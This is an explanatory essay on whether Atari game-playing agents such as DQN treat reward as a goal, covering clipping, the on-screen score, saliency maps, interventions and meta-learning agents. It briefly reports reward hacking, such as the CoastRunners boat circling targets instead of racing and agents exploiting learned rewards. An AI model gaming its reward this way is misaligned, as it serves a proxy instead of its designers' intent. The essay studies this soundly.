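Value estimates also reflect any changes researchers make to the reward before training. Zahavy and colleagues found what looks like an example in Pacman. By their account, an ordinary brick earns 1 point and each of the four bonus bricks in the corners earns 5. A bonus box that occasionally appears for a short time earns 100, so a player who wanted points would welcome it.

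Zahavy and colleagues mapped the network's hidden-layer activity and found that states with a visible box formed a separate group. The network therefore distinguished these states from others, but it gave them relatively low values. The researchers attribute the low values to reward clipping, which made the box worth 1, the same as a brick.

Clipping is a good explanation for why the box didn't raise the estimates sharply. It doesn't fully explain why they were low, because a visible box still offers a reward of 1. Other features of those states may have mattered, such as the number of bricks left, which also differed between the groups on the map. Training a second network on unclipped points would test the explanation directly.

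Seaquest is a less clear case. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. Bringing six divers to the surface earns a bonus, which rises from 50 points per diver to as much as 1,000 as the game goes on. The network's estimates did not rise when a diver was nearby or on board, and the agent never collected more than two. It scored about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts. Clipping shrank the bonus for divers, but Zahavy and colleagues also point out that shooting an enemy earns a reward at once, while rescuing divers earns nothing until the submarine surfaces with all six. That delay alone might have kept the agent from learning to rescue them.

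### The boat that never finished its race

An agent that gives up a game's apparent aim to collect points looks like a clear case of reward as a goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes one playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course.

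The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing its laps to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

OpenAI describes the agent in this example as "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals above other measures of success". That describes the behaviour well, but it could suggest that the agent had some idea of a reward signal. DeepMind (2020) avoids that suggestion by explaining that the rewards for hitting targets changed the optimal policy to going in circles. Any method that learned to earn the most reward would have tended towards the same laps, whatever its network contained.

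A network like DQN's could produce the laps using only predictions of the return. Suppose that a lap of the lagoon takes 100 turns and earns 3 points at the end, and that the route to the finish has four more targets, one every 50 turns, each worth 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth about 1.73 and finishing the race about 1.33. The network would give a higher value to steering into the circle, so the program would steer that way. This calculation uses no information about what a race is for, what a score is or where the points come from. OpenAI's post doesn't describe the agent's network, so this particular agent may have represented more than the predicted return, but the circling gives no reason to think so.

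The laps also don't show whether the agent had reward as a goal. One agent might circle because training had attached high values to pictures of a boat approaching a target. Another might circle because it understands that there is a score and that circling raises it. The two would behave alike in ordinary play, since hitting a target always earned points. To distinguish them, a researcher could keep the targets on the water but stop awarding points for hitting them. The first agent, with its weights frozen, would keep circling, while the second would leave once it had evidence that the points had stopped.

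The case that DQN has reward as a goal rests on how it chooses moves. On nearly every turn, it takes the action with the highest predicted return, which sounds a lot like wanting reward. It could still want reward even if it keeps breaking bricks after they stop earning points, just as a person who walks to a bakery without knowing it closed yesterday still wants bread.

But the person will turn back on seeing the closed shutters, whereas a DQN whose weights are frozen after training has no comparable way to respond to a change in the reward. Any evidence of the change would have to reach the network through the pixels. Reward is the DQN's goal only in the sense that its outputs predict the return and the program picks the action with the largest output.

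## What the score on the screen could tell an agent about its reward

In most Atari games, a frozen DQN's input pixels include a running score. A person watching this score could soon work out which events earn points. How much information a network could extract from it depends on how much of the score remains visible after the image is shrunk, and on how closely the score matches the reward signal.

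### How much of the score reached the network

The 2013 version of DQN shrank the screen to 110 rows and kept 84 of them, in a crop that Mnih and colleagues say "roughly captures the playing area". The 26 discarded rows correspond to about 50 of the original 210. The paper doesn't give the crop's position, but Breakout's score is at the top of the screen and its paddle is near the bottom. To keep the paddle, the crop would have had to remove most of those rows from the top, so the 2013 network probably never received Breakout's score.

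The 2015 version stopped cropping the screen and instead scaled all of it down to the square input, which became the usual practice. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, describe the same procedure for their own agents and call the design standard. Agents that used this procedure had the displayed score in their input.

The digits were tiny, though. Shrinking the frame from 210 rows to 84 and from 160 columns to 84 leaves 40% of the height and 52.5% of the width, so a digit 10 rows tall and 8 columns wide comes out about 4 pixels by 4. An 8 needs at least five rows to look sharp, three for its horizontal bars and two for the gaps between them, so on four rows the bars and gaps blend into shades of grey. A network would have less trouble reading it than a person would, because there are only ten digits, the console draws each one the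 same way every time, and the ten blurred shapes are different enough to tell apart.

Merging neighbouring frames can also garble the score, because the merged image keeps the brighter value of each pixel. Suppose the score uses seven-bar digits, like those on a digital clock, and goes from 3 to 4 between the two frames. The merged image contains the bars of both digits, which together form a 9. The next image shows a 4.

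### A running total and a clipped change

If the score in Breakout is 105 and the ball hits a 7-point brick, the display changes to 112, the emulator returns a reward of 7, and the learner clips the 7 to 1. A network would have to read both totals and subtract to get the 7 from the screen, but it only has to detect that the digits changed to get the 1.

Clipping makes the training reward easier to infer from the display. In a game whose score only goes up, the clipped reward is 1 when the total has changed and 0 when it hasn't. A network that receives four images at once can detect a change without recognizing the digits. One of DQN's first-layer filters can cover a whole shrunken digit, and it could give each pixel there a positive weight in the newest image and an equal negative weight in the image before it. While the digit stays the same, the two images cancel and the filter outputs 0,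 whatever the score is. When the digit changes, some of its pixels get brighter and others get darker, and a few such filters over different parts of the digit would detect nearly every change.

Comparing the score across images reveals only recent points. A feed-forward network that receives four images could detect a change in the score during the three turns between them. Earlier points are already included in the total in all four images, so comparing the images doesn't show when they were scored.

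In Pong, the screen shows one total for each player. Both totals only go up, but a point for the opponent brings the agent a reward of −1. The network would have to respond differently to a change in each total, and nothing on the screen marks which one is the agent's.

Nothing marks the score as special to the learner in other games either. It takes up a small part of the 7,056 pixels in each image and shares the screen with things like the oxygen bar in Seaquest. If a programmer changed the emulator to draw random digits in place of the score, the rewards for the same moves would stay the same. So even a perfectly legible score would give a network information about points in the game, but not about their effect on its weights.

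The score on the screen is also of little use for choosing moves, because it shows the points a player has already earned, while a value estimate predicts future points. In Breakout, the ball's position and direction are much more useful for predicting the next point than the score is.

### Networks trained to predict reward from the screen

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) directly tested what a network can learn about reward from Atari images. They studied reward functions learned from data, which researchers use when nobody can write down a formula for the reward. They trained convolutional networks on recorded play by an expert program. Each network received a stack of four grey images, prepared as for the 2015 DQN, and had to output a reward of 1 if the player had just scored and 0 otherwise. The stack came from after the move, so a score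 display that updated immediately could reveal the reward.

To find out what the predictors relied on, Michaud and colleagues blurred one region of the image at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, the ball mattered most consistently. The reward is certainly 0 when the ball is far from the bricks, and probably 1 when it is close and moving towards them. In Seaquest, the score display mattered most consistently.

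The difference comes from when each game updates its displayed score. Seaquest updates it at once, so the image that accompanies a reward already shows the new digits. Breakout updates it one step after the emulator returns the reward, so the digits still show the old total when the predictor has to output a 1. The researchers point out that the Seaquest predictor could just check whether the pixels had changed, without having to understand the digits.

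The Seaquest result is good evidence that a change in the score is still detectable after the frame is shrunk, at least in that game. It is weaker evidence about DQN's own network, which is not trained to output the reward that has just arrived. Michaud and colleagues trained their predictors to do that, so any clue to the reward could improve the predictions.

They also ran the trained predictors on images with the score removed. The Breakout predictor still output 0 and 1 at the right times, but the Seaquest predictor became much noisier. They then trained new players with PPO for 10 million steps, with and without the score on the screen. Some players trained on the true reward and others on the output of a predictor. All of these predictors had learned from images with the score. The table gives each player's return in true reward.

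| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

Removing the score from the Seaquest screen reduced the return of players trained on predicted reward by 24%, and that of players trained on the true reward by 47%. If the players had depended on the predictor's reading of the score, those trained on predicted reward should have lost more. The noisy predictions were still good enough to train a player that did better than random play.

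The players trained on the true reward are closer to DQN. Taking the score off the screen left their reward signal unchanged, yet they did 28% worse in Breakout and 47% worse in Seaquest, so they may have used the display in some way. But Michaud and colleagues give no error bars and don't report how many players they trained for each figure. The standard PPO agents that Nikulin and colleagues trained averaged 618 points in Breakout, with a standard deviation of 209, so a gap of 100 points could be chance if it comes from one or two players. The Seaquest gap is harder to attribute to chance, because the same PPO agents averaged 1,920 points there with a standard deviation of only 37, although they trained for five times as many steps as Michaud's players.

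A simpler experiment by Michaud and colleagues shows that a predictor can be accurate without using the rule that generates the reward. In a small grid, an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square in one of two corners. The predictor had apparently learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible, since in ordinary play the goal disappeared only when the agent stood on it. It output nearly 1 when the researchers deleted the goal from the image, and nearly 0 when they drew two goals and put the agent on one of them.

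### Why researchers hid the score

Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score when testing reward-learning methods on Atari games, because a network that receives it as input may not have to learn anything complex about the game. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had already removed it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained agents on human judgments instead of the game's own reward. A person watched two clips of play, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one. A network called the reward predictor learned to assign rewards that would explain these choices, and the agent trained on those rewards.

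The predictor's basic formula for the chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips. If the sums are 2 and 1, the formula gives the first clip a 73% chance. Training adjusts the predictor until these chances fit the recorded choices.

In some experiments, a program replaced the person and chose whichever clip had earned more reward in the game. With the score visible, the predictor could have matched those choices from how the digits changed in each clip. The agent might then have played well, but that would have been poor evidence that the method could teach a robot a task with no visible score, such as the paper's example of cleaning a table.

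Christiano and colleagues noted that the score display could be used to "trivially infer the reward" and covered it with black in all seven of their games. They also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, a car race. Both readings were probably clues to the reward too, because the ship count drops when the player destroys a ship, and a faster car overtakes more of the others, which is how a player scores in Enduro.

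The agent's policy took the same images as the predictor, with the score blacked out, and had no reward input. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was still enough to learn most of the tasks in the study, which also included simulated robots. An agent can evidently learn to play without seeing its score or receiving its reward as an input.

Hiding the on-screen score matters more when a network supplies the reward. In ordinary DQN training, the digits and the reward both come from the game's internal score, so painting over the digits doesn't change the reward. In reward learning, the network's output replaces the r in the learner's target. If that network responds to the digits, as it did in Seaquest, changing how they look could raise or lower the reward.

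In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a DQN-based agent on a learned reward in nine games. The agent outplayed humans in two of them without using the games' own rewards. The researchers also found reward hacking, in which an agent earns high predicted reward by doing things that the people giving feedback didn't want.

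### When the score is part of the game

The score might be useful to a network for a reason unrelated to reward. Nikulin and colleagues noticed that none of their agents ever scored more than 864 in Breakout. The game puts up a second wall of bricks when the player clears the first, but never a third. To get around this, their software overwrote the score in the emulator's memory with 432 as soon as it reached 864, and the game's own code then put up a new wall. The score evidently determines whether the player gets more bricks.

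Zahavy and colleagues give a different maximum, 896, made up of two walls worth 448 points each. The bricks in the Atari 2600 version support the lower figure. Its wall has six rows of 18 bricks, with two rows worth 7 points a brick, two worth 4 and two worth 1:

18 × (7 + 7 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 18 × 24 = 432

Two walls are worth 864 points. The figure of 448 fits one wall of the arcade original, which had eight rows of 14 bricks, with two rows at each value of 7, 5, 3 and 1 points per brick. Zahavy and colleagues probably took their maximum from a description of the arcade machine.

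On the first wall, the score equals the total value of the missing bricks, so the digits add nothing to what the bricks already show. On the second wall, the score equals that total plus 432. The two walls otherwise look the same, as Zahavy and colleagues point out, so only the score on the screen distinguishes them.

That difference can greatly change the correct value estimate. Suppose one 1-point brick is left and the ball is about to hit it. If the display shows 431, the hit brings a reward of 1 and a fresh wall. If the best estimate for the fresh wall is 5, the value of the position is 1 + 0.99 × 5, or 5.95. If the display shows 863, the hit brings a reward of 1 and then nothing, so the value is 1. To estimate both values correctly, a network would have to use the digits, just as it uses the position of the ball. If the 2013 crop did remove the score, that version of DQN could not distinguish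 the two positions and would have given them the same estimate.

Relying on the score digits can also hurt an agent's play. Zahavy and colleagues worried that a network trained mostly on Breakout's first wall might overfit to the scores displayed during it and fail to recognize the second wall as the same task. They report that the best agents of the time scored around 450, only about 18 points into the second wall. This fits their worry, but agents could also stall there for other reasons.

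The agents trained by Nikulin and colleagues often got further. The researchers tested 15 network designs on the modified game without retraining them, and every design scored higher on average than in the normal game, by 0.3% to 7.7%. Since the averages rose, the reward evidently didn't include a loss of 432 points when the displayed score reset from 864 to 432. The test doesn't show how the networks would handle unfamiliar scores, though, because after the reset the third wall came with the same digits as the second.

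### Agents that received the console's memory

Some agents' networks took the console's 128 bytes of memory as input, so they received the score without any shrinking or blurring. Breakout's score is among those bytes, which is why Nikulin and colleagues could overwrite it.

In *Learning from the Memory of Atari 2600*, Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016) trained networks that took the console's memory as input to play Bowling, Breakout and Seaquest. These networks performed about as well as a screen-based network, and in Seaquest the ones that used only memory did better. The score bytes may not explain this, because the same memory also records the positions of objects in the game.

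Even these bytes differ from the reward. The console stores two decimal digits of Breakout's score in each byte, multiplying the first digit by 16 and adding the second. When the score goes from 105 to 112, the byte for the last two digits goes from 5 to 18 (1 × 16 + 2). The byte rises by 13, the score rises by 7, and the clipped reward is 1. A network that receives a single snapshot of memory also has no previous score to subtract from the new one. The bytes are unlabeled too, so nothing in the input identifies the two that hold the score.

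## Experiments on whether trained agents used the displayed score

An agent can receive the score in its images and still ignore it. Researchers can test in three ways whether a trained agent uses the score. A saliency map shows how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel. An intervention changes the score on the screen during play, and researchers compare the agent's results with those from an unedited game. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the score from the network's activations, the numbers its layers produce.

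### Saliency maps of the score digits

Zahavy and colleagues calculated how much DQN's value estimate would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Their maps from several games showed that the estimate was sensitive to the score digits. They took this as support for their worry that DQN comes to rely on the scores shown during Breakout's first wall. They suggested training an agent without those pixels but didn't do it, and they didn't change the digits during play to see whether DQN would choose different moves.

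Michaud and colleagues trained agents with the score removed, which is close to the proposed experiment, but their results can't settle the question. With or without the score, the agents averaged fewer points in Breakout than it takes to clear the first wall, so a typical agent never reached the second.

A saliency map can also mark pixels that have no effect on play. If a different digit raised all four of DQN's Breakout estimates by 1, the map would mark the digit strongly and the move would stay the same. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, found what looks like a real case of this. One of their agents was a "dueling" version of DQN, which builds each value estimate from two parts:

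Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A over all actions)

V estimates how good the situation is, and A estimates how much better or worse each action is than the others. V is the same for every action, so it can't affect which action has the highest estimate. When this agent played Seaquest, the maps marked the oxygen bar more clearly for V than for A, and the agent never learned to surface for air. Low oxygen means the game will soon end, so lowering V then makes the estimates more accurate even if the network has not learned which action would help. Score digits could affect DQN's estimates in the same way.

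Rosynski and colleagues also found that plain gradient maps, the kind Zahavy's team used, were very noisy. They got clearer maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as it works back from the output to the pixels.

Saliency maps are stronger evidence when researchers can compare them with maps from a control network. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes an experiment in which networks learned to copy an expert player's moves from Atari frames with added "hint pixels". For some networks the hints helped to predict the expert's moves, while for a control group they were random. After 3 million frames, every network played at or above the human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly between the groups in all three games. However, this comparison relied on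 hints the researchers had planted and on control networks for which those hints were useless, whereas Zahavy's team had no DQN that was known to ignore the score.

### Changing the score in Amidar

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims had further experimental evidence. The claim about DQN and the score pixels was not one of the three, and neither was another paper's claim that its agent attended to the score because the score was important in calculating the value estimate.

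They then tested some explanations of their own. In Breakout, their maps marked the tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when they moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways, including the tunnel, the marking became weaker or stronger depending on the direction, which showed that the map had depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

Atrey and colleagues tested the use of the score in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player must walk every passage of a grid while avoiding enemies. Their agent used A2C, a close relative of A3C, with the image-processing design of the 2015 DQN. Its saliency maps nearly always marked the player's own figure, and the displayed score was often just as salient. Atrey and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that the agent might have learned to associate a rising score with higher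 reward, or that it might be using the score as a cue to its position. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that takes the same route every game will have the same score at the same junction. If it always reaches a junction with 57 points, it can learn to turn left when the score is 57 without using the rest of the picture.

The researchers edited the score in ToyBox, a remake of several Atari games that lets researchers change the state of a game while it runs. They made four kinds of edit:

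| Edit | What the display showed | Correlation between changes in reward and saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Went back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Random | Jumped to a number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed | Stayed at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Countdown | Started at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 points every step | 0.119 |

The results for each edit to the displayed score are averages of 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps of a game. All four edits changed the total reward, usually because the agent died early. The reset and random edits, which showed numbers in no sensible order, made play worse. However, the saliency of the score changed over time in nearly the same way as in the unedited game.

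This is good evidence that the agent's moves depended on the digits, which no saliency map could have shown. It also shows that the maps are a poor guide to that dependence. The table gives the correlations between changes in reward and changes in saliency for maps made by masking the score. Even the largest, 0.274, accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation. The correlations were also weak for gradient maps like those Zahavy's team used, at between 0.26 and 0.29 under the random, fixed and countdown edits.

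According to the paper's main text, all but one of the correlations in the table were statistically insignificant, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for every correlation except the one for the fixed score, three of the four. These low p-values still don't validate the saliency maps, because they probably overstate the evidence. They match what 1,000 independent measurements would give, but running totals from successive steps are nearly identical and so aren't independent. The researchers also held the reward constant and set the saliency to zero after an early death, which alone could produce some correlation.

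### Why the Amidar results don't settle the explanation

The reset and random edits seem to have disrupted play the most, and neither explanation predicts this well. If the network had linked a rising score to reward, the fixed score and the countdown, which never rise, should have disrupted play at least as much as the random numbers, which rise about half the time. If the network had used the score to find its place on a route, a fixed score should have misled it about as badly as a random one.

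The network may also have made no use of the score. In training, the digits always matched the rest of the picture, so nothing pushed the network to remove weights that responded to them by accident. When the edits made the digits jump, those weights could have disturbed the output in ways that training had never corrected. This explanation fits the reset and random edits better than the countdown, which also changed the digits on every step. In many games, though, the countdown may have stopped changing early, because at 20 points a step it reaches zero after 150 steps.

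An agent could use the displayed total as a position cue if "57" meant the same junction every time, or use increases in the score as a sign of reward, since they show that the player has just scored. The main difficulty is that all four edits made the total wrong and also removed or scrambled the increases, so worse play could have come from either change.

The experiment also covers only one game and, as far as the paper describes, one trained agent. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of agent arbitrary because they wanted to test explanation methods rather than explain this agent. Another network trained on Amidar might respond to the score differently, or not at all.

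### Cues that work only in a familiar game

Sonic the Hedgehog, a game for a later console, provides clearer evidence that a score display can serve as a cue. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents earned reward for moving right through a level, so the points on the screen were not their reward signal. Saliency maps nevertheless highlighted the scoreboard, which includes a timer. The researchers then trained an agent that received only the scoreboard as input. It reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, the threshold at which they stopped training the ordinary agents.

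An agent can use the on-screen timer as a cue for when to act because the game is deterministic. If Sonic always meets the same gap after 12 seconds, the network can learn to jump when the timer reads 12, but that rule fails on a new level. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, reward on 11 unseen levels rose by 10%, both for a network with DQN's image-processing design and for a second design. Zahavy's team proposed a similar experiment for Breakout and expected a result in this direction. The Sonic result makes the position-cue explanation of the Amidar results more plausible, but the Amidar agent could still have used its score in another way.

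Atari agents rely on other accidental cues too. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) built 50 variations of 16 Atari games by overwriting the console's memory during play. They tested agents that had trained on the original games for 10 million frames, with the standard stack of four small images as input. In the original Pong, PPO agents won by an average of 16.0 points. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle stand still from the time it returned the ball until the agent hit the ball back, the same agents lost by an average of 12.6 points. They had learned to follow the opponent's paddle, which normally tracks the ball, instead of the ball. Agents trained on the changed game won by 18.1, so the change hadn't made the game too hard.

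Saliency maps had not revealed the problem, because they marked both paddles and the ball, as expected for an agent that played properly. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that such maps aren't enough to detect this kind of error and that researchers need to vary the game.

None of the variations they evaluated hides or changes the displayed score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) also trains agents on the original games and tests them on versions that should be easier or equally hard, using a larger set of agents and games. These tests measure reliance on cues in general, not how much any agent relied on its score. The Pong result makes it more plausible that an agent would use the score as a cue, since it shows that agents can learn to rely on a substitute for the ball even when the ball is visible.

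Researchers could use the same approach for the score, but overwriting it in the console's memory would be risky in a game like Breakout, where the score also controls when new bricks appear. Changing only the digits in the image sent to the network would be safer.

### Reading the score from the network's activations

Researchers can also check whether a network's output retains information about the score. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used the source code of 22 Atari games to identify what individual bytes of the console's memory represent. They produced 308 labels, 49 of them for scores, clocks, lives and other displays. For each label, they trained a linear classifier to predict the byte's value from the 256 numbers that a network produced for an image. They kept the network's weights fixed, so an accurate classifier meant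 that those numbers already contained the information in an easily readable form.

Their measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the classifier is right when it gives a certain value with how many cases of that value it finds. Most of the networks in the study had learned from images without any reward. In an appendix, Anand and colleagues also probed PPO agents that had trained on 50 million frames, and they describe the results as preliminary:

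| Network | Average F1 over all labels in 22 games |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the most common value) | 0.11 |
| Trained PPO agent | 0.27 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.38 |

Training on reward seems to have made the games' variables harder to read from the network's activations. In Breakout, the average across variables was 0.23 for the PPO agent and 0.34 for the untrained network. In Seaquest, it was 0.50 for the PPO agent and 0.64 for the untrained network. These averages combine the score with object positions and all the other variables, and there is no separate figure for how well the PPO agents' activations encoded the score.

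On images from the PPO agents' games, the probes recovered the score, clock, lives and other displays from the activations of an untrained, randomly initialized network with an average F1 of 0.44. That network had learned nothing, so the information came from the input images and remained in the activations. A similar result from a trained agent would therefore not show that it had learned to track the score.

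A network can learn to encode the score well without reward. ST-DIM, a method from Anand and colleagues, trains a network to recognize which images directly follow one another. In Boxing, probes read the player's score from this network with an F1 of 0.88 and the clock with an F1 of 0.92. The digits are useful for the training task because they help place an image in time. The network never received a reward signal, so it couldn't have connected the score to one.

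A low F1 doesn't show that an agent ignores something. The PPO agent that supplied the images for Pong averaged 21 points, the largest possible winning margin, yet the probes on PPO's Pong activations averaged an F1 of 0.09, about as low as for the untrained network. An agent could hardly win every rally without tracking the ball or the opponent's paddle in some form. The activations may have encoded this information in a form that a linear classifier can't read, or only as precisely as the agent needed. Similarly, a network might detect that the score has just changed without keeping a record of the total, and a probe for the total would miss this.

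The figures also don't carry over directly to DQN. Anand and colleagues gave their networks single frames at the full 210 by 160 pixels, where the digits are much sharper than in the usual shrunken frames. Unlike DQN's stack of four frames, a single frame can't show that the score has just changed.

Combining a probe with an intervention would give better evidence. Once a probe has found a pattern of activations that corresponds to the score, researchers could alter that pattern without changing the image. If the agent's moves then changed in a consistent way, the network would be using the score information rather than only encoding it.

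### Separating a position cue from a stand-in for reward

Two edits to the displayed score would distinguish between the explanations that the Amidar experiment left open. The first is to add 100 to every total. Each increase would still appear at the right moment, but "57" would become "157", so a network that used the score to tell how far the game had progressed would misjudge it. The second is to show each increase ten steps late. The total would still be correct most of the time, but its changes would no longer coincide with the reward. If adding 100 hurt play and the delay didn't, the network was probably using the total as a cue. The opposite result would suggest that it responded to the changes. Both edits should use totals that were common in training, so that unfamiliar digits don't hurt play by themselves.

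Another check would be to retrain the network on a version of the game with a random pause at the start and less predictable enemy movement, so that a given score no longer goes with one particular situation. If the score was useful only as a position cue, the retrained network should rely on it less.

A network that responded to changes in the displayed score might still not be acting to bring them about. Training on most Atari games would do little to teach this, because the rest of the picture already shows where points come from. A decisive test needs a game in which the displayed score is the only evidence of what earns reward.

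Researchers could adapt the game with two identical levers, only one of which gives a reward, by showing the score on the screen and marking the lever that the agent pulled last. A feed-forward network that takes four images as input could then learn to pull the same lever again if the displayed score has just changed, and to switch if it hasn't. It could score as well as a network with a reward input.

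After training, researchers could freeze the weights and reverse the display, so that the score rises when the agent pulls the unrewarded lever and stays still when it pulls the rewarded one. A network that used the display as a stand-in for reward would settle on the unrewarded lever by the second turn and average half a point of actual reward per game.

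## Game agents that did receive or predict reward

A designer can give a network its reward by adding one number to the input, the reward from the last action. Two research groups did this in 2016, and at least one of DeepMind's later Atari agents had the same input. Other networks output a prediction of the next reward, and one design takes a target return as an input. DQN's designers left all of these out of its network.

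### A two-armed bandit whose payoffs swap

The game with two identical levers was a bandit, a problem in which levers, or arms, give rewards at different rates. The writer Gwern Branwen argues against Turner's essay using another two-armed bandit, taken from the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick. The left arm gives a reward of 1 and the right arm gives 0. After training, the network's weights are frozen and the rewards are swapped.

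The first example is a network with no input. It has a single weight w and picks the left arm with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−w)), so at w = 0 it picks each arm half the time. REINFORCE raises w when the left arm gives a reward, and once w reaches 5, the network picks left 99.3% of the time. After the swap it still picks left at that rate and earns about 7 points per 1,000 pulls, because its computation is the same on every turn.

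Resuming training would help, but slowly. Without a baseline, REINFORCE changes w on each pull by an average amount proportional to the probability of left times the probability of right. That product is 0.25 at w = 0 but 0.0066 at w = 5, because the network rarely tries the arm that now gives reward. Unlearning therefore starts about 38 times more slowly than the original learning.

Now suppose a recurrent network receives its last action and reward as inputs, and trains on many games in which the arms sometimes swap. After a swap, it pulls the left arm a few more times, gets nothing, and moves to the right arm. Its hidden state, the set of numbers it carries from each turn to the next, changes while its weights stay the same.

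How many failures a player should see before switching arms depends on how noisy the payoffs are. Suppose the left arm pays 80% of the time and the right arm 20% until they swap, and that the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 999. A failure on the left arm is four times as likely after a swap as before it, so each failure multiplies the odds by four. The odds are 256 to 999 after four failures and 1,024 to 999 after five, so a player who wants the most reward should switch after the fifth. If the payoffs were certain, one failure would be enough. The network could behave this way without calculating odds, by keeping a rough count of recent failures in its hidden state.

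The training games matter as much as the reward input. If the left arm had given the reward in every game, using that input would not have improved the recurrent network's training results, and the network could have kept pulling left after the swap, like the network without the input.

### Networks that learn while their weights are frozen

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a general method. At each step, a recurrent network received the current situation, its last action, the reward for that action and a flag that marked the end of an episode. It faced the same problem for several episodes in a row, and its hidden state carried over between them, resetting only when a new problem began. It was trained to maximize the total reward over the whole series. Since different problems called for different strategies, the network had to use the results of its past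 actions to identify the problem it was facing.

This kind of training is called meta-reinforcement learning. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state. Exploring early raises the rewards of later episodes, so training encourages exploration without a separate rule for it.

On bandits with 5 arms and 10 pulls, the RL² network averaged 6.7 points, against 5.0 for random play, and matched the best hand-designed method. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it averaged 438.9, well below the 463.7 for a method called the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins method's choices, and it did as well as the original. So the network could represent a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found. They also tested RL² in a 3D maze that stayed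 the same for several episodes, so a network that found the target once could go straight to it the next time.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2016) tried much the same design at DeepMind in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Their network used an LSTM, a recurrent layer with gates that control what it keeps. In most experiments, it received the last reward as a plain number. After 20,000 training games of 100 pulls each, with its weights frozen, the network beat two standard bandit methods on new two-armed bandits, though not the Gittins index. When the researchers removed only the reward input, performance fell to chance. The curves average the best five of 100 training settings, so they reflect the method's best results more than its typical ones.

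One experiment by Wang and colleagues closely resembles the swapped bandit. The arms' reward probabilities changed during each game, often in some games and rarely in others, and only the history of rewards indicated which kind of game it was. To measure how quickly the network adapted, they fitted a simple learning rule to its choices. The rule's learning rate was higher for games with frequent changes, so the network had learned to adjust its speed of learning to the game, and it made this adjustment with its weights unchanged.

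This also worked with images. In another task, the network received an 84 by 84 pixel view of two unfamiliar pictures. One was worth 1 and the other −1 for the whole episode, while their positions changed at random. The trained network had to guess on the first trial, but from the second trial on it chose the rewarded picture every time, even when its first guess had been wrong. Only 43% of training runs of the better design reached this level. DQN's network would fail at this task, as it would with the two identical levers.

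### Which Atari agents received their last reward

Not all later agents took reward as an input. DeepMind's IMPALA, a system for training on many machines at once, used a recurrent layer for 3D tasks. But its Atari agents were all feed-forward and took a stack of four images, as DQN did (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018, *IMPALA*).

A single IMPALA network learned all 57 Atari games at once without receiving reward as an input or a label for the game it was playing. It reached a median of 59.7% of the human score. The games reward different things, but they also look different, so the images were enough for the network to select the right behaviour.

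R2D2, from 2019, received its reward as an input. *Acme* (2020) describes it as an extension of DQN with an LSTM layer added to the value network. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019), which built on R2D2, states that the original agent's LSTM takes the previous step's reward and action as inputs. The learner uses each reward in the training target, as in DQN, and one step later the reward also enters the network, where it can affect the next move.

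R2D2 also kept more information about the size of its rewards. Where DQN clipped them, R2D2 compressed its value estimates with the function

h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x

A return of 100 becomes 9.15 and a return of 10,000 becomes 109, so the ratio between them falls from 100 to about 12. This keeps training errors to a manageable size.

R2D2's network received reward as an input, but that doesn't show how much the network relied on it. An ordinary Atari game scores the same way every time, so R2D2's training resembled the bandit in which the left arm always gives the reward. The input might still have helped the network detect events that were hard to see in the small images, and the LSTM could use it to keep a running count of points. But training on one game with fixed scoring does little to teach a network to find out what earns reward, as the bandit networks learned to do.

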